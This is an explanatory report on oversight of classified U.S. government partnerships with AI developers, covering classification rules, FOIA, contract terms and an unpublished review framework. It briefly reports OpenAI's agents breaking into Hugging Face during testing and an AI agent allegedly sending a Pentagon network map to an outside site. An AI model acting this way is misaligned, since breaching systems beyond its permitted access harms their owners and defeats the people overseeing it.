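# Oversight and Transparency in Classified Government-Industry Partnerships on Advanced AI

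## What these partnerships are and what classification changes

Governments get most of their advanced AI from private companies. A few developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, build the frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time). Governments buy and test these models and have begun to adapt them for their own purposes. A partnership is any standing arrangement in which a government and an AI developer supply, test, adapt or build advanced AI together. Most of the documented partnerships are in the United States, and much of the work is classified, meaning the government has formally restricted information about it because disclosure could damage national security. Legislators, judges, inspectors and voters all have some part in overseeing how a government uses a powerful technology, but classification keeps many of them from seeing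 the facts they need.

### Supply, testing and joint development

In a supply partnership, a company installs its model on the government's secret networks and officials use it there. On May 1, 2026, the U.S. Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, announced eight such agreements. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, and gives the purpose as "lawful operational use". Some of the companies already had contracts and others were still settling the details, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (*Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026), and the department did not announce when the models would be available on those networks or what, if anything, it would pay. Anthropic, one of four firms in an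 earlier round of Pentagon agreements in July 2025, is missing from the list after a dispute over limits on use. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the Pentagon's technology chief considered the removal of Anthropic's models from classified systems about 90 percent complete.

In a testing partnership, the developer gives government scientists access to a model, usually before release, so that they can find out what it can do that bears on national security. The government does not buy the model for use. The U.S. Commerce Department's testing center announced such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. (The center was then called CAISI; the government renamed it later that year, and its initials are now CAISSI.) By that date it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models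 still unreleased, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from its parent institute, NIST. Developers frequently hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see what the model can do when it would otherwise refuse. The agreements also support testing in classified settings. They build on August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which the center has since renegotiated, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. A U.S. executive order of June 2026 added a testing role for the National Security Agency (NSA), the U.S. signals intelligence service. Britain's AI Security Institute works on similar terms. A British minister confirmed in October 2026 that it was testing the latest models under voluntary agreements, though he did not name them all, according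 to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

Joint development, in which government and industry would build a frontier model together, is mostly a proposal. In November 2024 a congressional advisory body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that equals or exceeds people at every cognitive task. MeriTalk reported this as the commission's top recommendation. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) analyzes a government-run project as a scenario and notes that development currently happens mainly in the private sector. The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is a science platform built on the national laboratories, though its founding order invokes the Manhattan Project. An essay from the Alexander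 Hamilton Society criticizes the program for having no mechanism to bring in the companies' work.

A Pentagon plan reported in March 2026 comes closest to a step toward joint development. It would let companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, according to The Decoder, the models could process classified material but could not be trained on it. The training would take place in a data center approved for classified projects, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. Both accounts rely on a report in *MIT Technology Review*, which cited a U.S. defense official, so the details may well have changed.

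These arrangements differ in whose secrets are at stake. When a company supplies a model, most of the sensitive information is the government's, including what officials ask the model, whom they ask about, and what they do with the answers. In testing, the company needs to protect an unreleased product, and the government needs to protect its test questions and findings. A joint project would put both sets of secrets in one place.

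### Levels, clearances and networks

The United States classifies information at three levels, confidential, secret and top secret, according to the German broadcaster DW's report on the May agreements. The level depends on how much harm the government expects disclosure to cause. To receive any classified information, a person must be cleared, meaning the government has approved them to receive it up to a given level.

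To see classified information, a person needs both a clearance and a need to know, which means that whoever holds the information must judge that the person requires it for an official task. An engineer with a top secret clearance who works on supply forecasts is not entitled to see the results of a targeting test, even if those results are only secret. Companies need a facility clearance, which is the government's finding that a firm may take part in classified work. A start-up without one cannot bid seriously for much of that work, however good its model is.

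Special access programs are classified programs with stricter access rules than their classification level normally requires. In practice, each program has a list of approved people, and anyone not on it is not allowed to know what the program does, or sometimes even that it exists.

The "Impact Levels" in the May announcement are a scale for computer networks. Impact Level 6 covers networks that handle secret data, while Level 7 is what Breaking Defense calls a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. Two of the Pentagon's classified networks, SIPRNet and the top secret JWICS, have no connection to outside networks. This isolation is good security, but it limits developers' ability to watch for misuse, which they can do when they serve a model from their own computers. When a model runs on an isolated government network, its developer learns only what the government allows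 the developer's cleared staff to see.

### The case for secrecy

Some of this secrecy is plainly justified, and oversight proposals that ignore the reasons for it tend to fail. The oldest reason is the need to protect intelligence sources. If an agency tests a model on intercepted messages, a detailed account of what the model does well can reveal whose messages the agency has been reading. Training makes the problem worse because a model that has learned from surveillance reports may hold traces of them in its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. The model itself could then become classified material.

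Weights also need protection because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission and try to remove its safeguards. The versions that companies give to government testers may already lack safeguards. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* considers information security as one argument for a single project, since thieves have fewer ways into one site with one set of weights than into several sites.

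Unpatched vulnerabilities are another reason for secrecy. A model capable enough to be worth testing for cyberattack skills will sometimes find real flaws in software that hospitals and power companies run, and a report that describes such a flaw before the vendor has fixed it helps attackers. Military plans also warrant secrecy, because an enemy who learns which vehicles a recognition model misses, and in what weather, knows how to hide.

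Test questions are a less obvious case for secrecy, but publishing them can ruin an evaluation. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 chemistry questions for checking whether models help people make dangerous substances. Scale, which built the set with CAISSI, kept the data away from the models because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. They learn the test and score well without having the ability or restraint it is meant to measure.

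Finally, unclassified facts that are harmless alone can together reveal something that would be classified. Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, gave this warning in IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026), a story about an AI agent that allegedly sent a map of an unclassified Pentagon network to an outside website. (Accenture said that an independent investigation had found the allegations to be without merit.) Williams is right, but his argument has no clear limit, since almost any fact about a program could contribute to such a disclosure.

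The other reasons for classification apply less widely than they first appear to. A software flaw is safe to discuss once everyone has installed the fix. A contract clause that forbids some use of a model does not expose a source or the model's weights. The Pentagon has also criticized its own practice. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that a department memo of October 2026 blamed outdated classification and declassification procedures for "dysfunction".

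### Following one error rate

The Pentagon already uses AI to search drone footage for threatening activity and possible targets. Suppose a company has adapted a model to find missile launchers in such footage, and one of the company's engineers wants to know how often the model is wrong. She runs it on footage in which human analysts have already marked every launcher, then counts the launchers it missed and the other vehicles it flagged by mistake. Both error rates are 5 percent.

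When launchers are rare, most alerts from a model that is 95 percent accurate can be false. If the footage shows 1,000 vehicles and 10 of them are launchers, the model will flag nine or ten launchers and about 50 trucks (5 percent of 990), so roughly five of every six alerts are false. An official who hears only "95 percent accurate" will badly misunderstand a true figure, so he also needs to be told the conditions of the test.

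The engineer can know all this only if her employer has a facility clearance and she has a personal clearance and a need to see the footage. Many of the people who built the underlying model will fail to meet at least one of those conditions. The first barrier to sharing information is therefore inside the company, and the researchers best able to explain a failure may never hear of it.

The agency should routinely be the next to receive the number, but Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, warns in her book *The Double Black Box* that companies may misrepresent how reliable their systems are, or "resist sharing their data or algorithms with the government". The quotation appears in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of the book by the civil liberties lawyer Faiza Patel (2025). A security clearance does not remove this commercial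 secrecy. Not every official who receives the number will see the problem with the trucks, either. In *Losing public law values*, the Miller Center's published excerpt from the book, Deeks cites the National Security Commission on AI, an expert body that Congress created. Its staff interviewed numerous officials who freely admitted that they did not understand basic AI concepts.

Agency lawyers have to judge whether a strike that relies on the model would be legal. A cleared lawyer on the program can get the 5 percent figure by asking for it, provided she knows that someone measured it. Deeks points out that government lawyers will struggle to trace what data a contractor used for training, and therefore whether anyone obtained it unlawfully. Deeks adds that learning what factors an algorithm weighs will be harder than asking a human policymaker. Even without AI, the Office of the Director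 of National Intelligence once misunderstood how the NSA's surveillance tools worked and, as a result, misdescribed them to the court that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance. Deeks expects that court to ask for error rates when a surveillance request relies on AI. Patel is less sure, and suggests that Congress could require the disclosure.

Members and staff of the relevant congressional committees can receive classified briefings, but they may learn only what somebody thought to ask about. Summarizing Deeks, Patel writes that legislators will not necessarily know why an AI-powered weapon failed or what part an autonomous system played in killing civilians, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. The Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), sent in July, accuses the department of releasing no meaningful information about contractual guardrails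 and of not telling Congress or the public how it uses the tools. This is a critic's account, and some committee may have had a closed briefing that the letter could not mention. Even so, a briefing for a few members would not inform the rest of Congress, which also votes on the funding.

The public gets almost no information about these partnerships. Deeks notes that the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, does not apply to contractors, and that the public generally lacks information about what the government's contracts contain. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) reports that White House rules requiring vendors to disclose certain facts when agencies buy language models do not cover national security systems. CAISSI might have provided a little information in its test reports, but it has stopped publishing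 its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The May 1 announcement reports that more than 1.3 million Defense Department personnel had used the department's unclassified AI platform in five months and had generated tens of millions of prompts, but it gives no figure for how often any model was wrong.

Classification itself keeps the error rate from the company's uncleared staff at one end and from people beyond the small group in Congress that may receive it at the other. Nearly everyone in between could lawfully learn the number. The obstacles for them are need to know, commercial secrecy, and a shortage of people who would think to ask for the number and understand the answer.

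### The double black box

Deeks calls the use of opaque AI inside a secret national security process a "double black box." The outer box is the secrecy that hides a decision from outsiders, and the inner box is the AI model itself. A modern AI system produces its output through a vast number of learned numerical operations, and neither its users nor, usually, its programmers can tell from these operations why it gave one answer rather than another. Even insiders with every clearance therefore cannot fully see how the decision was made. In *The Double Black Box*, her essay for Just Security, Deeks argues that this combination weakens all the usual checks on the executive, from congressional committees to inspectors general, and that no single remedy will be enough.

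The outer box, secrecy, and the inner box, model opacity, need different tools. Clearing more reviewers addresses only secrecy, and better methods for explaining models address only opacity. Secrecy is the main obstacle to learning the 5 percent error rate, because people can count a model's mistakes without understanding its reasoning. But if the military moves the model from desert to forest, that rate may no longer hold. It depends on what the model was responding to, such as the shape of the launcher or the color of the sand around it, and opacity hides this. The only safe response is to test the model again, and someone must have the authority to insist on it.

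The comparison with human decisions is open to challenge, because a model is in one respect easier to check than a person. A human analyst's account of his own reasoning may also be wrong, and nobody can run the analyst ten thousand times on old footage to see how often he errs. But this advantage is real only if somebody independent runs the tests and sees the results, which the secrecy of the outer box can prevent.

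Deeks counts companies among the possible new checks on government because they have expertise and infrastructure that agencies need. Patel is skeptical, because these firms press for military adoption of AI and warn against regulation. She also notes that, by Deeks's own account, their involvement makes the double black box worse.

### What oversight has to establish

Deeks writes in Just Security that overseeing classified activity largely means ensuring that the government acts lawfully, effectively and accountably, and that it has to justify what it does. Whether the launcher model can be used lawfully depends partly on its error rate, because the law of armed conflict requires an attacker to distinguish military targets from civilians and to take feasible precautions. A commander who relies on the model's alerts without further checks, when most of them are triggered by trucks, would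 have trouble showing that he had met these requirements. The reviewer also has to know what data went into the model and whether the law reserves the judgment in question for a human.

A lawful system can still work badly, so someone also has to check how well it works. Secrecy directly undermines that check because fewer people might spot a mistake and mistakes are easier to hide. Deeks cites the Gulf of Tonkin incident of 1964, in which the White House falsely claimed that North Vietnam had attacked two American destroyers. She argues that if more officials and members of Congress had known the truth, Congress would probably not have given President Johnson such open-ended authority to use force in Vietnam.

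Responsibility is harder to establish than either of these. After a drone strike that kills civilians, outsiders often cannot tell whether the Defense Department or the CIA carried it out. If an AI model was involved, responsibility could also lie with the developer, the contractor that adapted the model, the official who approved it or the operator who trusted its alert. Deeks calls the result "double unaccountability" in the Miller Center excerpt. She mentions that Volvo has accepted responsibility in advance for accidents that its self-driving cars cause. A partnership could similarly name the person or body that answers for a model's errors before anyone uses it.

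Officials in a democracy have to be able to explain why they chose to act, at least to someone with the standing to object. When an ordinary decision is secret, the reasons still exist, and an overseer with access can demand them. When a decision rested on a model's output, such as flagging a vehicle, the official may be able to say only that the model flagged it and is usually right. Whether that explanation is good enough depends on the model's error rate and on whether the overseer has seen it.

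## What may be classified and what the public can be told

Whether an overseer sees the launcher model's error rate depends partly on whether an official has classified it. Officials' power to classify comes mainly from *Executive Order 13526*, which President Obama signed in December 2009. The text is available from the Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that oversees the classification system. The order appears to still be in force. *Exemption 1*, a guide to government records law from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, described it as the governing order in early 2025, and no successor is publicly known.

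### The decision to classify

An official may classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have "original classification authority", which is the power to make something secret for the first time. The information must belong to the U.S. government, be under its control, or have been produced by or for it. It must concern one of eight listed subjects. The official must also judge that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage.

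Original classification authority belongs to the President, the Vice President, agency heads, other officials whom the President designates, and officials who receive it from them in writing. Only government officials, not company executives, can hold this authority. Holders must take training every year, including on how to avoid overclassification, and those who miss it lose the authority until they complete it.

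The list of subjects that may be classified excludes very little in AI. It includes weapons systems, intelligence methods, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of systems. That last category covers almost anything a tester learns about a frontier model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

The harm test is more demanding, at least on paper. Information is confidential if its disclosure could cause damage, secret if the damage could be serious, and top secret if it could be exceptionally grave. An official who wants to classify the launcher model's miss rate would have to explain what an enemy could do with it. An enemy gains a little from knowing that the model misses one launcher in twenty, but much more from knowing that it misses launchers parked under netting, so the overall rate and the detailed list of failures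 may deserve different treatment. Officials are supposed to leave information unclassified if they have significant doubt about the need to classify it, and to choose the lower level if they have doubt about the level. But the order states that the first rule gives nobody a right to go to court.

The order also bars officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. They may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security. If the launcher model mistook a truck for a launcher and a strike killed the driver, the agency could not lawfully classify the report to spare itself embarrassment. But it could classify much of the report to protect the drone's sensor, and an outsider who cannot read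 the report would struggle to prove the agency's real motive.

Secrecy under the order is supposed to end, so the official has to name a date or event on which the information becomes public. The date is normally no more than ten years away and at most 25, with exceptions for things like human sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. Records of permanent historical value lose their classification automatically after 25 years, but agencies can exempt some of them, including those whose release would impair the use of state-of-the-art technology in a U.S. weapon. An AI model from 2026 will be obsolete well before 25 years have passed, and so will most lessons about how to supervise it. An event therefore suits AI better than a date. For example, the official could write that a test result becomes public when the military retires the model.

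People with authorized access who believe in good faith that a classification is wrong are "encouraged and expected" to challenge it. Agencies must protect them from retribution and give them an impartial reviewer, and challengers can appeal to an interagency panel. The director of the oversight office can also order an agency to declassify information, but the agency may appeal to the President, and the information stays classified during the appeal. Only people with access to the information can use the challenge procedure, but others can request a declassification review if they can describe the document well enough for the agency to find it. These reviews don't cover information from the sitting President's White House staff.

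### How a guide binds a company

Most people who mark a document secret apply an earlier decision rather than make a new one as described above. When the company's engineer writes up her test of the launcher model, she checks the program's classification guide, which sets out which facts are classified, at what level and for how long. She needs no classification authority to do this, but she also has no discretion, because the order requires her to respect the original decision and carry its markings forward.

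A classification guide for the launcher program might leave the existence of the contract unclassified, make the overall error rate confidential, and make the model's performance against particular vehicles secret for ten years. A less careful guide might classify all performance data as secret in a single line. That line would keep every later error rate out of public debate, and nobody would have to describe the harm from disclosure again. An overseer who wants to know why a program releases so little should ask for the guide before the documents.

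The Federation of American Scientists counted more than 2,000 classification guides in use when Obama signed Executive Order 13526, and called them "the detailed operating instructions of the classification system". An official with classification authority must personally approve each guide in writing. Agencies must also review their guides periodically with subject experts and publish an unclassified report on the results. Congress was also concerned about overclassification and passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act within a year of the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*.

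A company comes under these rules through its contract. The National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (32 CFR Part 117) sets the duties of every company that holds a facility clearance. These companies must store classified material properly, limit it to cleared employees with a need to know, report security problems, and accept government inspections. Each classified contract comes with a DD Form 254, on which the agency states the clearance the work requires, the classification guides that apply, and the rules for any public release. The main contractor gives its subcontractors the same kind of instructions.

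The release rules on the form matter for transparency because they also cover unclassified information about a classified contract. A company therefore usually needs the agency's approval before it can discuss even facts that are not secret. If a developer declines to describe a clause in its contract, that is not evidence that the clause is classified. The company could challenge a guide it thinks is too broad, but that would mean challenging its own customer.

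### When a developer's own research can become secret

Suppose an AI developer, using its own money and computers, discovers a training method that makes models much better at finding software flaws. No official may classify that discovery under the 2009 order, however dangerous it looks, because the government does not own or control it and nobody did the work for the government.

The answer changes if an agency paid for the research, the developer used classified information to do it, or the government buys the rights. A contractor that produces information it believes should be classified must protect it and send it promptly to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. That decision must still meet the other conditions.

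Testing partnerships can make it hard to separate classified information from a company's own. If NSA analysts discover that an unreleased model can break into a certain kind of factory controller, their finding is government information and they can classify it. The company still owns the model and the results of its own tests. But an engineer who attended a classified briefing on it and later reached the same finding independently would struggle to show that she hadn't relied on the briefing. A developer can reduce this problem by keeping dated records of what its staff had found before the government told them anything.

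Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that if Congress gave officials the power to classify private AI research, the law would probably lead to "prior restraints", meaning government bans on speech before it is published. Courts presume these unconstitutional. To overcome the presumption, the government would have to show that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. It failed to do so in 1971, when it tried to stop the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Although the papers were already classified, the government still needed a court order to block publication.

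Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that AI had not yet shown its destructive potential the way nuclear weapons had. The government has somewhat more evidence now, because OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing in 2026, but that is still far from irreparable damage to the nation. Mark and Scher also think the constitutional protection probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights.

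Under the Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, information about the design of nuclear weapons, the production of their fuel, and the use of that fuel to produce energy is secret from the moment someone creates it. The Act calls this information Restricted Data, known to lawyers as "born secret." No official has to classify it, the government need not own it, and the time limits in the 2009 order do not apply. If an AI model assembled a working nuclear weapon design from scattered public papers, the Act's wording would seem to make the output secret as soon as it appeared on a private company's server, though no court has ruled on this.

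Courts have barely examined the Act's effect on private speech. In 1979 a federal district judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing what it called the secret of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter containing much the same information, so no higher court reviewed the decision. Criminal cases seldom test the law either. Mark and Scher point out that prosecutors avoid trials because a trial can reveal more secrets.

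Mark and Scher treat the Act as a ready precedent for dangerous AI research, but they also describe a case in which secrecy worked without such a law. In 1940, the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues voluntarily withheld several papers, including one showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists ruled graphite out after a faulty measurement and spent the war short of heavy water, the alternative they had chosen. Voluntary secrecy worked because a small group of people knew which result mattered. AI researchers are far more numerous, and the same advance may improve both a cyberweapon and a spreadsheet assistant. A born-secret rule for AI would therefore cover a lot of ordinary work. It would also remove the requirement that an official describe the harm, a description that an overseer can test.

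The government can also restrict a private model without classifying anything. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led the company to suspend two models worldwide, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), a court brief from a nonprofit that opposes the administration on this issue. The bureau lifted the controls on June 30. The classification order's limits on secrecy don't apply to such a directive, because it restricts access to a product rather than information about it.

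### Asking for the records

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), an agency may withhold requested records only if an exemption applies. Exemption 1 covers classified records, which must be "in fact properly classified" under an executive order, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. A classification stamp is therefore not enough in principle, and a judge may read the document in private to check. In practice, judges usually defer to an agency's prediction that release would cause harm. Agencies must still release the unclassified parts of a document if they can separate them. In 1973 the Supreme Court ruled that a document containing some classified information could be withheld in full, but Congress changed the law the following year.

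Exemption 3 applies when another statute requires or permits secrecy, which is how agencies withhold Restricted Data. Exemptions 4 and 5 require no claim about national security. Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential business information, and Exemption 5 protects internal deliberations and legal advice. In an AI partnership, they can cover such things as prices, details of how a model works, and the discussions that led to a contract term. An agency could therefore withhold much of a contract file even after declassifying all of it.

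An agency may also refuse to confirm or deny that it has the records. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The 2009 order allows such a response only if the existence or nonexistence of the records is itself classified. The War Department could not plausibly refuse to confirm its agreements with the eight companies it named in May 2026, but it might be able to refuse if somebody asked about a ninth company in a special access program.

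Officials can classify a document even after somebody has requested it, as long as the government has not officially released it. They must decide document by document, and the agency head, the deputy or the senior official responsible for classification must direct the decision or take part in it personally.

Persistent requesters do get documents about AI partnerships. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes how The Intercept, a news site, sued under FOIA with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and obtained more than 400 pages about the Pentagon's July 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, along with later amendments. Many of the pages were heavily redacted, but the documents still showed what the companies had agreed to build, which the official announcements had described only vaguely. One contract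 concerned OpenAI's work on classified networks. The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies when it published in September 2026.

That was about fourteen months after the companies signed, too late for readers to use the documents to influence the original deals. The case also shows that a contract for work on a secret network need not be entirely secret. The Pentagon could have published the same redacted pages without a lawsuit and with no greater harm to security. If agencies had to release a redacted contract within, say, 90 days of signing, the public would get the same text about a year earlier, and the agency's lawyers would do roughly the same work.

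### Publishing numbers without cases

FOIA depends on someone knowing what to ask for. Civilian agencies publish yearly inventories of how they use AI without waiting for a request. A 2020 executive order started these inventories, and Congress later put them into law. They leave out national security systems, which the law defines to include systems for intelligence work, military command and weapons. An inventory might list a chatbot that answers farmers' questions but omit the launcher model. Because the exclusion depends on the kind of system, not on whether a given fact about it is secret, unclassified facts are left out along with classified ones.

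Public reporting on surveillance is a better model. The Director of National Intelligence has published yearly surveillance statistics since 2014, and the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 made many of them compulsory. The report on 2023 named no targets but estimated that there were about 268,000 under Section 702, a law that lets the government collect foreigners' communications from U.S. companies without a warrant for each person. Readers can see whether the total is rising and compare it with what officials told Congress when they asked for the power. The USA FREEDOM Act also lets companies report how many national security orders they receive, but only in ranges, such as 0 to 499, so that one additional order reveals little.

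An agency could publish how many AI systems it runs on classified networks, how many it tested before use, how many failed, and how many it suspended. The numbers would not reveal which system failed or why. Ranges would help where the totals are small, because "one system suspended" could point to a particular program if a company's engineers were seen to stop work at the same time. The definitions have to be public too, because an agency that counts an incident only after confirming that someone was harmed can report zero incidents every year.

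### A framework that is unclassified and unpublished

The sharpest dispute over AI secrecy in 2026 is about an apparently unclassified framework for government review of frontier models before release. Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, told officials to agree on this voluntary framework with AI developers. Some "trusted partners" would also get the models early. The administration completed the framework around August 1. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported two days later that the administration would not disclose the contents, who had seen them, or when companies would start using the framework. It was still unpublished on October 13, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*.

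The administration has given very little public explanation. Protect Democracy quotes an unnamed White House official who told Axios that something being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it to everyone. The June order provides for secrecy about the benchmarking process, which determines whether a model is a "covered frontier model" and so comes under the framework. Protect Democracy reads the order as classifying only that part of the framework.

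Officials could defend the secrecy more fully than they have in public. Publishing a precise threshold would let a developer train a model to score just below it. Details of the review could show foreign intelligence services where unreleased models are stored. The administration could also argue that because the framework is a voluntary agreement, it is more like a contract negotiation than a regulation, and the government has no obligation to publish its rules.

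The last argument depends on whether companies can decline. The June order disclaims any mandatory licensing, but the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The criticism extends beyond this liberal think tank. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, quotes Adam Thierer of R Street, who usually opposes tech regulation, criticizing a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The suspension of Anthropic's models in June gives the critics some support, because a company that has watched the government shut off a competitor's product at 90 minutes' notice may not feel entirely free to decline.

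Some objections concern fairness between companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among those at the White House meeting on the framework in August, and one of Nolan's sources said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed it. Reports suggest that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a national security risk, but Nolan's source said that neither state-of-the-art capabilities nor national security risk was clearly defined. Smaller developers and developers of open-weight models fear that customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and the right wants the text published, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. In October two Democratic senators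 asked officials how much the industry had influenced the framework, according to Gold (2026) in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*.

Other objections concern the public's ability to judge the rules. The nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in a post that Nolan quotes, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Protect Democracy argues that California's legislators had to vote on AI standards without seeing the federal ones, and that investors were committing money under rules they could not read.

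Officials who leave a document unclassified but unpublished avoid the limits on classification. They do not have to describe the damage that disclosure would cause or set a date when the secrecy ends. The bans on using classification to hide mistakes or restrain competition do not apply, and an official who doubts the need for secrecy has no appeals panel to go to. A properly classified framework with an unclassified summary would have made it easier to hold officials to account.

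FOIA is the main legal tool left. On August 7, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the complete text and for records showing which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government relied on (*Combined FOIA Requests*, 2026). Agencies have 20 business days to answer an ordinary request. Protect Democracy also asked for faster treatment, and the agencies had ten days to rule on that. The Office of the National Cyber Director said it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The White House science office said the request should have come by another route, and the Commerce and Treasury departments did not respond in time. Protect Democracy sued on September 1.

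The science office soon released a first set of 132 pages, Marcus (2026) reported on September 15 in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. Marcus, a prominent AI critic, found nearly everything of substance blacked out, apart from the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussion. Protect Democracy said that it expected to agree on a schedule for further releases. Its brief cites a supporting precedent from 2006, when a court ordered faster handling of records about the legal basis for warrantless wiretapping. That order concerned speed, however, and an agency can meet a deadline by releasing pages that are blacked out.

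De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes publishing the test for which models the framework covers while keeping the benchmarks secret. She takes the idea from export controls. For decades the government has published unclassified limits, such as the length of an encryption key or the speed of a processor, so companies could work out their obligations while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. For AI, officials could publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, the standard of evidence, and the steps by which the NSA director decides. Before a developer finishes training a model, it should be able to predict whether the government will want to review the model.

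The comparison is imperfect, as De Mooy recognizes, mainly because nobody can reliably judge a model's cyber skill from its design, whereas a manufacturer knows its own product's key length. The usual substitute is the amount of computation used in training. An earlier U.S. federal threshold was 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵. A company can deliberately stay under such a threshold, or give a model dangerous capabilities through additional training that adds little to the total. De Mooy therefore wants the public number to serve only as a first screen, backed by capability tests and a power to update the criteria.

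Used this way, the proposal resolves most of the worry about gaming. A model above the public line would go to the government, which would use the secret benchmark to decide whether it was covered. Publishing the line would reveal nothing about the questions in the benchmark. Some dangerous models would still fall below the line, so officials would need to be able to ask for those too, and they could publish how often they did so. The other reasons for secrecy are even easier to answer. Disclosing how long a review may last or how an organization becomes a trusted partner poses no plausible threat to national security. De Mooy reports that roughly 100 organizations have early access and that the government has published no criteria for choosing them.

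She also wants yearly unclassified figures on how many models were reviewed, how long the reviews took and what their outcomes were, as well as prompt public notice when a review leads to a restriction. Public reporting under the framework would then be similar to the surveillance statistics.

### Sorting eight facts

The 2009 order already provides a basis for telling different audiences different amounts. Authors must mark which portions of a document are classified. If the classified part is small, they should put it in a separate annex whenever practicable, so that the rest can circulate more widely. The order also limits classification on the grounds that harmless facts become dangerous in combination. Officials may classify a compilation only if it reveals a connection that the separate facts do not, and that connection itself meets the standard for classification.

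The table applies this approach to the imagined launcher partnership. "Legislators" means members of the responsible committees and their cleared staff, and "cleared reviewers" means inspectors or technical experts with a need to know.

| Fact about the partnership | Who should see it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The company's name, the contract's maximum value and its length | Public | The Pentagon already announces partners by name, and an enemy gains nothing it can use. |
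| The clause requiring a human analyst to confirm every alert | Public | It states a rule of conduct and exposes no source or technique. |
| The number of serious errors in the past year, as a range | Public | A range shows a trend without identifying an operation. |
| The overall miss and false-alarm rates, with the test conditions | Legislators | An enemy could use them to judge whether hiding is worthwhile, but the people who fund the model have to know whether it works. |
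| The country where the military is using the model | Legislators | It could reveal a current operation, yet it bears on whether Congress has authorized the use of force there. |
| The vehicles and camouflage that the model fails to recognize | Cleared reviewers | It amounts to instructions for evading the model. |
| The drone footage used in the test | Cleared reviewers | It shows where the drone flew and how well its sensor sees. |
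| An unfixed flaw that lets an outsider change the model's answers | Cleared reviewers | Every additional reader increases the risk of an attack before the repair. |

The miss and false-alarm rates are the hardest to decide whether to classify. There is a good argument for publishing at least the false-alarm rate, because civilians could learn from it how often the military might mistake their trucks for launchers, while an enemy would learn little about how to hide a real launcher. An official who wants to withhold it should have to explain why the combined rates are more dangerous than that rate alone.

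Some rows should also change over time. The flaw can move to the public column once the company has repaired every copy of the model, and the country can move there when the operation ends or the government acknowledges it. The classification guide should name these events in advance. Otherwise a fact tends to stay classified, because officials risk a reprimand only if they release it too early.

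Legislators can do their job without seeing the camouflage list, as long as they know that someone independent has read it and that the summary they received is accurate. A cleared reviewer could confirm both in one unclassified sentence. If she found that the error rates came only from desert footage while the military was using the model in a forest, she would need to be able to tell the committee without asking the program's permission.

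## Contract terms on permitted uses, company access and remedies

In the imagined launcher partnership, a clause requires a human analyst to confirm every alert. That clause does little unless someone can find out when analysts stop confirming alerts, report it, and expect action. The Pentagon's real agreements with AI companies contain similar limits, and some of the text is now public, so readers can check whether it meets the same conditions.

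### Agreements outside the ordinary rules

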